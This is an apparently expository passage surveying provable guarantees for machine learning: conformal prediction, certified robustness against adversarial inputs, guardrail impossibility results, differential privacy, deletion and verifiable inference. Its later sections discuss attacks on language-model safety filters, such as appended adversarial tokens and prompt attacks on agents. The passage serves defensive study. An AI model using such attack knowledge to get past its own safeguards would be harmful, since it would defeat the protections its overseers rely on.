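Here wᵢ is calibration patient i's share of the total weight, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution she came from and the new patient's, which is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event. If the distribution shifts by 0.01 percentage points with each arrival, coverage under these weights falls by at most 2 points. The bound explains why it makes sense to favour recent cases when conditions drift. But the hospital sees only one patient from each distribution, so it can't measure the distances and doesn't know how much coverage it has lost.

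Isaac Gibbs and Candès made no assumptions about the data in their 2021 method, adaptive conformal inference. It handles cases one at a time and changes the error level α after each of them:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the set for case t missed the true answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. The level therefore holds steady when there are nine successes for each miss.

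The proof is mostly bookkeeping. If the level falls below 0, the method returns every possible answer and cannot miss, so the level rises again. If it exceeds 1, the method returns nothing and must miss, so the level falls. It therefore never leaves the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T cases shows that the difference between the number of misses and αT is the total change in the level divided by γ. It follows that

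| share of misses − α | ≤ ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / γT

If the level starts at 10%, the share of misses is guaranteed to be between 0.9% and 19.1% after 1,000 cases, and between 9.1% and 10.9% after 10,000.

This guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, including one chosen by an adversary, but it only concerns the long-run frequency. A method that gave nine of every ten patients a set containing every possible answer and the tenth an empty set would satisfy the same kind of guarantee. The misses may also cluster in the first week of an epidemic, when accurate ranges matter most. The method also needs the true answer after each case. A hospital finds out how long a patient stayed, but it may never find out whether someone it sent home had the disease.

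### Bounding a chosen loss

Coverage treats every miss as equally bad. For a system that marks fractures on X-rays, missing one fracture out of five is better than missing all five, so a hospital may prefer to limit the average share of fractures missed. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and three co-authors introduced in 2022, limits the average of any loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. A setting λ controls caution, and a higher λ means more marks on the image. The hospital chooses the smallest λ whose average loss on the n calibration patients is at most α − (1 − α)/n. The expected loss on the next patient is then at most α.

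With 99 calibration patients and α = 10%, the total loss across the 99 has to be at most 9, an average of about 9.1%. If the hospital could also see the next patient's loss, it could choose the smallest setting λ* at which the average over all 100 is at most 10%. Because the patients are exchangeable, her expected loss at λ* is the same as anyone else's, so it is at most 10%. The hospital can't see her loss, but it is at most 1, so at the setting the hospital actually chose, the total over all 100 is at most 9 + 1 = 10. That setting is therefore at least as cautious as λ*, and more caution cannot increase the loss, so her expected loss there is also at most 10%. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the procedure is split conformal prediction again, and Angelopoulos and colleagues use this argument as one of their proofs of coverage.

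Some losses do increase with caution. More marks mean fewer missed fractures but more false alarms, and a loss that combines the two may be lowest at an intermediate number of marks. Learn then Test, a method from 2021, covers such cases. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes it as testing many hypotheses at once. The hospital lists K candidate settings before it looks at the calibration data. For each setting, it tests the hypothesis that the true average loss exceeds α, and approves the setting only if the data would be very unlikely under that hypothesis.

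If each test has at most a δ/K chance of wrongly passing its setting, then by the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ every setting that passes has an average loss of at most α. The hospital can choose among the passing settings however it likes, for example by cost, even using the same data. With 20 settings, 1,000 independent patients, α = 10% and δ = 5%, a setting passes a test based on Hoeffding's inequality if its measured loss is at most 4.5%. If each case is simply right or wrong, an exact binomial test raises that limit to about 7%. If no setting passes, the hospital needs more data or a better model.

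Conformal risk control bounds the average loss over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky hospital can exceed the limit without knowing it. Learn then Test gives a stated confidence that the settings a hospital approved with its own data meet the limit, which seems more useful to someone who will calibrate only once. However, it requires a larger margin and independent samples, while conformal risk control requires only exchangeable ones.

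Farzaneh and Simeone describe several extensions of Learn then Test. One bounds a quantile of the loss, such as the level that 95% of patients stay below, and another enforces several requirements together. A sequential version lets the hospital check results as they come in and stop labelling once it has enough evidence, without invalidating the guarantee. Another version, for when expert labels are scarce, adds many labels from an automatic grader and uses the expert labels to correct the grader's bias. Labels are a particular problem for generated text. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) uses a conformal threshold to filter out risky claims, and people have to judge each claim in every calibration answer.

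## Certificates against altered inputs, from 2013

In 2013, two research groups independently found that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to an input can change an accurate classifier's answer. Battista Biggio and colleagues demonstrated this on neural networks and on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Christian Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated it on deep image classifiers, using altered images that look the same as the originals to a person, and called these images adversarial examples. A classifier with this weakness can still satisfy every error bound and coverage guarantee described so far, because those concern inputs that arrive by chance and don't protect against somebody who picks the input.

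Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that these changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. A simple linear classifier shows how both can be true. Suppose it multiplies each of the 150,528 brightness values in a small colour photograph by +1 or −1 and adds up the results. If every value moves by a tiny amount ε in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 150,528ε. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about √150,528 · ε, or 388ε. The chosen change therefore moves the score about 388 times as far as random noise of the same size.

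Researchers first responded with defences such as adversarial training, in which the network learns from the most damaging altered inputs an attack can find. The attack may miss worse ones, so this gives no guarantee. Brau and colleagues describe how defences repeatedly worked against known attacks until somebody built or tuned a stronger attack. A certificate avoids this by covering every change up to a stated size, including those no attack has found.

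### What a certificate covers

A classifier f is robust at an input x, with radius ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The inputs x′ form a norm ball around x, where the norm is the chosen measure of a change's size. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single number. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, a radius of 2/255 in this norm allows every value in the image to change by up to two steps. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

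This worst-case guarantee holds even if a dishonest trainer has planted a backdoor that testing cannot detect, as long as the trigger changes the input by no more than ε. Because a stable label can still be wrong, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the model's label is both correct and certified at a given radius.

### Exact verification

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which treats robustness as a constraint problem. A solver searches the ball around the original input for an input that gets a different label. It either finds such a counterexample or proves that none exists. Reluplex handles networks made of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once the solver has fixed which neurons have positive inputs, the remaining problem is linear and easy to solve.

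Take a toy triage network with two neurons. Let t be a patient's temperature in degrees above 37, and p her pulse above 80, in tens of beats per minute. The network computes

h₁ = max(0, t + p)

h₂ = max(0, t − p)

score = h₁ − 2h₂ − 2.5

and labels her urgent if the score is positive. At 39 degrees and 100 beats, t and p are both 2 and the score is 1.5. Now allow errors of 0.3 degrees and three beats, so that t and p can each lie anywhere from 1.7 to 2.3. The input to h₁ is always positive, which leaves two cases. If t ≤ p, the score is t + p − 2.5, which is at least 0.9. If t > p, it is 3p − t − 2.5, which is at least 0.3. The score is positive in both cases, so no error of this size changes the label.

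With k undecided neurons there can be 2^k cases. Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete, so an algorithm that solved every instance quickly could also solve a large family of other hard problems quickly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set from the field's annual contest in which networks encode logic puzzles. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable, one output shows whether the puzzle is solved, and the other rejects inputs that aren't exactly 0 or 1. Finding an input that satisfies both conditions solves the puzzle, and the network needs only one hidden layer to encode it.

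Checks can succeed on particular networks even though the problem is hard in the worst case. An early application was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds for each check. The work also has to start again whenever developers modify the network. In *Provably reliable machine learning systems*, Ugare (2025) tries to avoid this with incremental methods.

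### Bound propagation

An approach that needs less computation calculates limits on each layer's outputs and uses them to calculate limits for the next layer. The simplest limits are intervals. In the toy network, h₁ lies between 3.4 and 4.6, and h₂ between 0 and 0.6. The lowest score consistent with those intervals is 3.4 − 1.2 − 2.5 = −0.3, so the method fails to certify a label that is safe. The intervals leave out how the two neurons are related, since h₁ is 3.4 only when the temperature is at its lowest and h₂ is 0.6 only when it is at its highest.

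Linear bounds keep that connection. On the range from −0.6 to 0.6, max(0, z) never exceeds the straight line 0.5z + 0.3. Putting t − p in place of z gives

score ≥ (t + p) − 2(0.5(t − p) + 0.3) − 2.5 = 2p − 3.1

This is at least 0.3, so the label is certified without splitting into cases. In larger networks the errors from such lines accumulate, and a failure to certify may mean only that the bounds are too loose. The best current tools then use branch and bound, which splits an undecided neuron into its two cases, recomputes the bounds for each, and continues until every case is settled or time runs out.

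Another approach limits the network's sensitivity by design, before training. A network has Lipschitz constant L if a change of size d in the input can never move the vector of scores by more than L·d. Its label then cannot change within a Euclidean radius of g/(√2·L), where g is the gap between the top two scores, found by running the model once. The product of the layers' constants can serve as L, but in an ordinary network it is so large that the certified radius is close to zero. Designers therefore build every layer with a constant of 1.

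### Randomised smoothing

Exact verification, bound propagation and Lipschitz limits all give proofs about the network itself. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that holds with high probability, but it works with any classifier, however large. It makes many copies of the input, adds bell-shaped random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label that wins the vote. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that if the top label has probability p > 50% under the noise, it cannot change within a Euclidean radius of

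R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a value must be for a share p of a normal distribution to lie below it. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.16.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and altering the input moves the whole cloud. Cohen and colleagues proved that, among all classifiers with the same p, the first to lose its majority has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the move. With p = 0.99, that boundary lies 2.33σ from the centre of the cloud, so the input has to move that far before half the copies fall on the wrong side.

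Since p is generally impossible to compute for a large network, the user must estimate it by sampling. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the user can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. A unanimous vote of 100,000 copies raises the radius only to about 1.9. The certificate covers the vote, not the original classifier, and every prediction requires many runs.

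### Current records and what they cost

The 2026 competition tested 13 tools on 3,373 problems in its main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters, although some of the problems for that network altered only a single pixel. One set of problems tested vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, but its designers limited them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters to make verification feasible.

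A high share of solved problems doesn't mean that the networks are robust or accurate. For one set of problems, the organisers trained image classifiers with recent methods designed to make certification easier. Ladner and colleagues give these results, where the radius is the largest allowed change to any brightness value:

| Images | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
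| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

Ordinary networks label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so even the small radius lowers accuracy on unaltered images by more than ten points. A classifier that must give every input in a ball the same label cannot use details finer than the ball, even when they are informative. Computing time also limits certification. A wider network at radius 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, but the verifier ran out of time on another 14.3% of images after 1,000 seconds each, so the network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%.

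Smoothing has made the most progress on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2023 by using a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove the noise before classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) claims a new record by training the classifier to handle the denoiser's mistakes. These percentages can be based on few images, as in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which uses a test sample of 250 and so has a margin of error of about six points either way.

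Most earlier Lipschitz networks had 32 million parameters or fewer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained ones with 1 to 2 billion parameters on ImageNet and raised certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1 by up to 8% over previous Lipschitz models. Accuracy kept improving as the networks grew. Certifying them requires no sampling, unlike smoothing.

The programs that produce proofs can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which did so once. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers, so a case very close to the boundary can give different results on different machines. Anyone relying on a proof must therefore trust both the verifier and the arithmetic. In the long term, the organisers aim to require proofs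 that a separate program can check.

### What a small ball leaves out

On images with brightness from 0 to 1, a Euclidean radius of 1.16 is too small to cover turning one black pixel white, which is a change of √3, or about 1.73. Szyller calls certified radii "still tiny for anything complex" and notes that norm balls don't cover rotations and colour shifts. Tilting a photograph slightly, for example, changes most of its pixels a great deal without changing what it shows.

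A specification can describe the real-world change itself. One benchmark in the competition covers every view from a camera that moves or turns, but only by around a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Another uses a generative model to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits. Its guarantee covers everything the generator can produce, but not realistic distortions the generator never learned.

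A ball can also be too large. For a patient just below the temperature at which treatment changes, a difference of 0.3 degrees may justify a different label. Requiring robustness there would force the classifier to make a mistake.

### Certified defences for text

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a small change to a text. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" adds one character but could kill a patient, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. One approach is to measure the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model assigns to sentences. Whether sentences with nearby embeddings have similar meanings depends on the model.

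The competition's safeNLP benchmark takes this approach for two classifiers, one that detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot and one for medical queries. Its designers altered characters and words in each sentence and had a language model paraphrase it. They then drew the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all the resulting embeddings. A verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. The proof covers any rewording whose embedding falls in the box, but a new user's rewording may fall outside it. Each classifier has only about 4,000 parameters and could at most screen messages for a larger system.

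Other defences certify a filter against a limited kind of edit. In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check for prompts to which an attacker has added text. To cover up to 20 tokens added at the end, it runs a safety filter on the full prompt and on the 20 versions made by removing the last token, the last two, and so on up to 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of the 21 versions must be the original request, so erase-and-check is certain to block the prompt if the filter flags that request on its own.

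The proof is short and doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the added text. But it covers only additions, so it gives no assurance about a reworded request or one that the filter misjudges even without added text. The extra checks also make the filter more likely to block a harmless prompt. If the additions can be anywhere, the number of checks grows quickly. Allowing for three extra tokens scattered through a 100-token prompt takes 166,751 checks.

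### Vassilev's guardrail theorem

Each of these defences covers a limited set of changes. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues that no finite set of guardrails can block every prompt it is meant to block. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026, and NIST, the US standards agency where he works, presented it as a mathematical proof that some prompt will always get through.

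The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If prompts can be any length, a policy blocks infinitely many of them, since one can always add harmless text to a blocked prompt. For a large number n, each blocked prompt x has a corresponding statement, "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts. If a checker could verify a proof of one of these statements, a program could search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt whose proof the checker accepts. That program would be roughly log₂ n bits long plus a constant, which is less than n when n is large. It would therefore output a prompt that had been proved to require a program longer than n bits, which is a contradiction. So the checker cannot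 verify any of these statements, even though infinitely many of them are true.

This reasoning works if the checker never accepts a false statement and the program can list the blocked prompts. But the statements it leaves unproved are about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is forbidden or gets past a guardrail. Vassilev concludes from the theorem that some prompts evade any policy, which doesn't follow. For example, a policy could forbid every prompt containing the word "password". Infinitely many prompts contain it, so the proof applies, yet a one-line program enforces the policy perfectly.

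The paper has a second theorem for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. Its proof includes the case where programs of up to n bits can output every blocked prompt. The statement about program length is then false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in this case because no checker can verify the statement, but a checker is right to reject a false statement.

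The conclusion may still be true of today's language models, but the support for it is empirical. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on agents almost always succeeded, and he describes how easily language can disguise a request. NIST advises organisations to keep searching for failures, update their guardrails and prepare to limit the damage when one is breached, which is sensible whether or not the theorem supports it.

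Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a limit on guardrails for a model's outputs. If a model can output any finite string, a guard that blocks exactly the forbidden ones exists only if some algorithm can decide which strings are forbidden, because the guard would be such an algorithm. No such algorithm exists for some policies, such as one that forbids programs that ever delete a patient's file. For any program M that doesn't delete patients' files, we can write another that runs M and then deletes one. The new program is forbidden exactly when M eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program. A guard that blocks everything forbidden by such a policy must also block infinitely many harmless outputs.

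Despite this theorem, a guard can block every forbidden output if it may also block some acceptable ones, and a list of banned phrases can be enforced exactly. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect guard exists in principle because the forbidden outputs form a finite list, though nobody may know how to write that list. The theorem sets no minimum average error. A system that can stop each action as it happens doesn't have to predict what a program will do. Ball and colleagues separately show that, under cryptographic assumptions, an efficient filter may not exist even where a perfect one does.

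A low average error is not enough when some users are adversaries. If one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, at least one request in 2,000 produces a forbidden output, however well the guard handles ordinary requests. Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule defined by meaning or effect specify a tolerated error rate, the pattern of use it applies to, and the adversary it must withstand.

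## Proving claims about a model to an outsider, from 2016

Certificates against altered inputs protect a classifier's owner from whoever supplies the inputs. But a patient, a regulator or a hospital buying a system may distrust the developer. They may ask what training revealed about a patient's record, how good the model is, or whether that model is the one answering their requests. Developers often keep their data and weights (the numbers that training adjusts) secret, so outsiders need guarantees they can check without seeing either.

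### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. Let M be a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a result, such as a trained model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[ M(D) is in S ] ≤ e^ε · P[ M(D′) is in S ] + δ

for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and every set S of possible results. The original definition had δ = 0. Later versions use a tiny δ to allow for very unlikely results that reveal more.

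Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record was in the training data. If ε = 1 and δ = 0, the model he sees is at most e, or 2.72, times as likely with her record as without it. His odds can therefore rise from 1:1 to at most 2.72:1, a probability of 73%. This holds even if he knows every other record in the dataset. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 52.5%, but at ε = 8 it is 99.97%, so the guarantee protects her very little.

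Szyller illustrates the idea with randomised response, a way of asking people sensitive questions. A patient who is asked whether she takes drugs flips a coin in private. On heads she answers truthfully, and on tails she flips again and answers yes for heads or no for tails. She says yes with probability 3/4 if she takes drugs and 1/4 if she doesn't, so the ratio is at most 3 and ε is ln 3, about 1.1. If a share p of patients take drugs, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + p/2, so the hospital can still estimate p.

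Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google applied differential privacy to deep learning in 2016. At each training step, they computed how each record would change the weights, shrank any change larger than a fixed limit, and added random noise in proportion to that limit. The noise hides the effect of any one record but makes the trained model less accurate. On handwritten digits, their models reached 90% accuracy at ε = 0.5, 95% at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8.

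The guarantee covers only what an attacker can learn because a person's own record was included in the data. If a model learns from other patients that smoking causes cancer, an attacker can still infer that a particular smoker is at risk.

### How privacy budgets add up

People often call ε a privacy budget because every use of the data uses up some of it. If one release multiplies the attacker's odds by at most e^ε₁ and another by at most e^ε₂, together they multiply them by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). If a hospital trains a new model on the same records every month, at ε = 1 each time, the total ε after a year is 12. An attacker who started with a 50% chance of being right could then have a chance above 99.99%.

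The same sum would make training hopeless, since each step uses the data again. In 2010, Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved a better bound. Apart from an extra failure probability δ′, k uses at ε each cost at most

ε · √( 2k · ln(1/δ′) ) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1)

For 10,000 steps at ε = 0.01, adding up the ε values gives 100. With δ′ set to one in a million, this formula gives 6.3. The total is lower because some steps give the attacker evidence that the record was there and others give evidence that it wasn't, and much of this evidence cancels out. Abadi and colleagues got tighter totals by tracking the noise in more detail and using the fact that each step sees only a random sample of the records.

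### Language models trained with differential privacy

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, which at its release was the largest open-weight language model trained entirely with differential privacy. Google reports a privacy budget of ε ≤ 2, with δ around one in ten billion, for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A person mentioned in many sequences gets a weaker guarantee, because the privacy loss adds up across them.

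Training with differential privacy seems to make VaultGemma somewhat less accurate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares models by FactScore, the share of statements in a generated text that a reference source supports. On scientific topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and 39.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, from 2019. On AI topics, the three models averaged 43.2%, 51.9% and 27.7%, respectively. Google trained VaultGemma on the data mixture of the older Gemma 2 series, so some of the gap to Gemma 3 may have causes other than privacy.

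An outsider who downloads the weights can't tell whether the developer added the noise. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews VeriDP, a system that proves the noise was added at every training step without revealing the data. It takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training record on one processor core and has handled models of up to 11.2 million parameters. At 8.5 seconds per record, one pass over a million records would take 98 days.

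### Certified deletion

A patient may also ask a hospital to delete her record after it has trained a model on it. Retraining without her record removes its influence, but in 2020 Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed a standard that takes less computation to meet. A deletion procedure meets it if the probability of every set of results differs by at most a factor of e^ε from its probability under retraining without her record. Their proof, which covers linear models but not deep networks, shows that one correction to the weights brings the model close enough to the retrained one for noise added during training to hide the difference.

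Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published another method in 2021. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model that used it. This removes the record's influence completely and works for any kind of model, but the developer has to set it up before training, and each model learns from less data.

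Nobody can verify from a model's final weights alone that a record was deleted. Suppose a simple model predicts every patient's stay as the average of past stays. With past stays of three, four and five days, it predicts four, and it still predicts four after the hospital deletes the record of the patient who stayed four days. An inspector who sees only the prediction can't tell whether that record is in the data. Changed weights don't prove deletion either, since retraining on the same records with different random numbers also changes them.

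Anvith Thudi and colleagues made the same argument for neural networks in 2022. Training uses small batches of records, and for a batch containing the patient, a developer can often find another without her that changes the weights almost identically. The developer could therefore present a plausible training history without her for a model that did learn from her. Thudi and colleagues concluded that an auditor has to check the deletion procedure, because only the procedure can count as evidence of deletion. This check still doesn't show that the developer kept no copy of the old model.

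### PAC verification of a model's quality

In *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026), a seller offers a model for $1 million and reports 80% accuracy. The buyer can confirm that figure with a few thousand fresh test cases and Hoeffding's inequality, but testing doesn't show whether 80% is good. Perhaps no model of this kind can exceed 81%, or perhaps a competent seller would have reached 95%.

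Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, defined PAC verification for this situation. The seller is the prover and the buyer the verifier, and both can sample labelled cases. With an honest prover, the verifier must, with probability at least 1 − δ, accept a rule h that satisfies

error(h) ≤ lowest error in the class + ε

If the prover is dishonest, the verifier must either reject or still end up with such a rule, again with probability at least 1 − δ, no matter how much computing power the prover has. This is useful only if the verifier needs fewer samples, or samples that are easier to obtain, than it would need to learn a rule itself.

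If the class is known to contain a perfect rule, an ordinary test is enough, because any rule with an error below ε qualifies. Otherwise the verifier has to find out the lowest error that any rule in the class could achieve, and the prover can help with this. For example, the class might consist of rules that flag every patient whose pulse exceeds some threshold. A seller offers one with an error of 15% and reports that 13% of all patients are urgent with a pulse below 80, while another 13% are not urgent but have a pulse above 90. A threshold of 80 or more misses everyone in the first group, and a lower one wrongly flags everyone in the second. So no threshold has an error below 13%, and the seller's rule is within two percentage points of the best. The buyer needs only enough samples to check the two percentages.

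Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to rules made of d separate thresholds. Learning such a rule takes a number of samples roughly proportional to d, but the verifier needs only about √d because it can test all the claimed percentages together. They also constructed a class of rules for which verification takes about as many samples as learning. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, then proved a lower limit for every class. As Shafer states it, a verifier using random samples needs at least on the order of √d/ε² of them, where d is the VC dimension.

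The prover can also obtain labels for the verifier. Goldwasser and colleagues cover a broad family of rules, including decision trees, that are thought to be hard to learn from random cases. Learning them is feasible if the learner can choose cases and request their labels, but that may be expensive. In their protocol, the prover obtains these labels, and the verifier can catch false answers by hiding cases whose labels it already knows among the requests. The proof assumes that every possible case is equally likely.

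*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) gives a protocol in which the verifier sends the prover as many samples as learning would take. The prover returns a rule and proves that no rule in the class fits those samples better by more than a small margin. The protocol saves the verifier computing time but no samples.

PAC verification uses samples inefficiently for a large neural network. If the VC dimension is 100 million and ε is 5%, it needs at least around 4 million labelled cases, ignoring constants. Testing the network on 10,000 cases measures the accuracy itself to within about one percentage point, and the buyer can compare that result with other offers.

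### Audits that query a model

Auditors can often only send a model inputs and read its replies. From those replies they can bound its error rate, or the difference in error between two groups, with the same statistics as any other test. But the bounds require a fixed system, and the developer can answer the auditor with one model and everyone else with another. Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated similarly, with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), an evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one being served.

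Augustin Godinot and colleagues proved in 2024 that if a platform's models are flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy an auditor uses to choose queries estimates properties such as equal treatment of groups better than random sampling. The platform could change such a model's behaviour on other inputs while keeping every answer it had given the auditor.

A cryptographic commitment removes some of this freedom. The developer publishes a short fingerprint of the weights, and under standard assumptions it can't later find different weights that match. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, build an audit on this:

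1. The auditor decides what to measure, such as the model's loss on medical text or how often it refuses dangerous requests.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts.
4. The developer reports the result and proves that the committed model produced it.

Because the texts come after the commitment, the developer can't train the model to do well on them. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights. For texts of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover the model's main operations, not a complete proof. The audit also doesn't establish which model answers the public, which requires evidence linking each reply to the same commitment.

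### Zero-knowledge proofs of a computation

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the committed model produces this output for this input.

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. Xia and colleagues describe how provers use the sumcheck protocol, which checks a sum of 2^n terms in n rounds. The prover claims that the total is v. It sends a low-degree polynomial g whose values at 0 and 1 should be the totals of the two halves, and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = v. The verifier then picks a random number r, and the prover must show that g(r) is correct, which is a claim about a sum with half as many terms.

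If the claimed sum v is false, any polynomial g that passes the check must differ from the correct one. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a random r almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim. Thirty rounds reduce a sum of a billion terms to one value, which the verifier checks against the commitments. For steps that aren't simple arithmetic, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table of valid pairs. In practice, a hash function usually supplies the random numbers, so anyone can check the proof later without talking to the prover.

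A proof is quick to check but slow to produce, because it must account for every intermediate value in the model's computation. zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed almost 15 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

Anthropic published FlashProve in November 2026. It generates proofs for replies from Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Help Net Security reports that it handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.8 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on an ordinary 24-thread processor. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as serving the same model normally. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) mentions an earlier system, VerInf,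 that took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model.

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of the reply, as Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable*. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard. In either case, a reply that the provider cut short still passes. Solberg's own system, Sable, checks every token, the stopping rule and any random choices. It proves a sequence of 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, which is 41 to 50 times as long as computing the sequence takes. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights.

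Both systems' proofs also apply to a modified model. Ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary with the hardware and with how many requests run together, so the developers replace it with exact integer arithmetic. The top-ranked next token in FlashProve's integer model differs from that of the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If these differences occurred independently at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match at every token about once in 1,100 times. Consistent with this, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated with ordinary arithmetic matched the integer model's top-ranked choice at every token. A provider that wants exact proofs therefore has to serve the integer model. The loss in quality can be small, as integer versions of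 two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

Weaker guarantees require less computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs for a random sample of a model's layers and reports a single run with Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers. If a provider tampered with one layer and the proof covered eight, the tampering would go undetected 90% of the time, but the chance of it going undetected in all of 30 tampered replies is about 4%. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* has the provider commit to all intermediate values and reveal those along a few random paths through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. But this method's security assumes that models that behave differently also have measurably different intermediate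 values.

Training is harder to prove than inference because a proof has to cover every update to the weights. VeriLoRA proves fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model. Xia and colleagues report that proving each step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps would take almost three days.

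### Trusted hardware and training records

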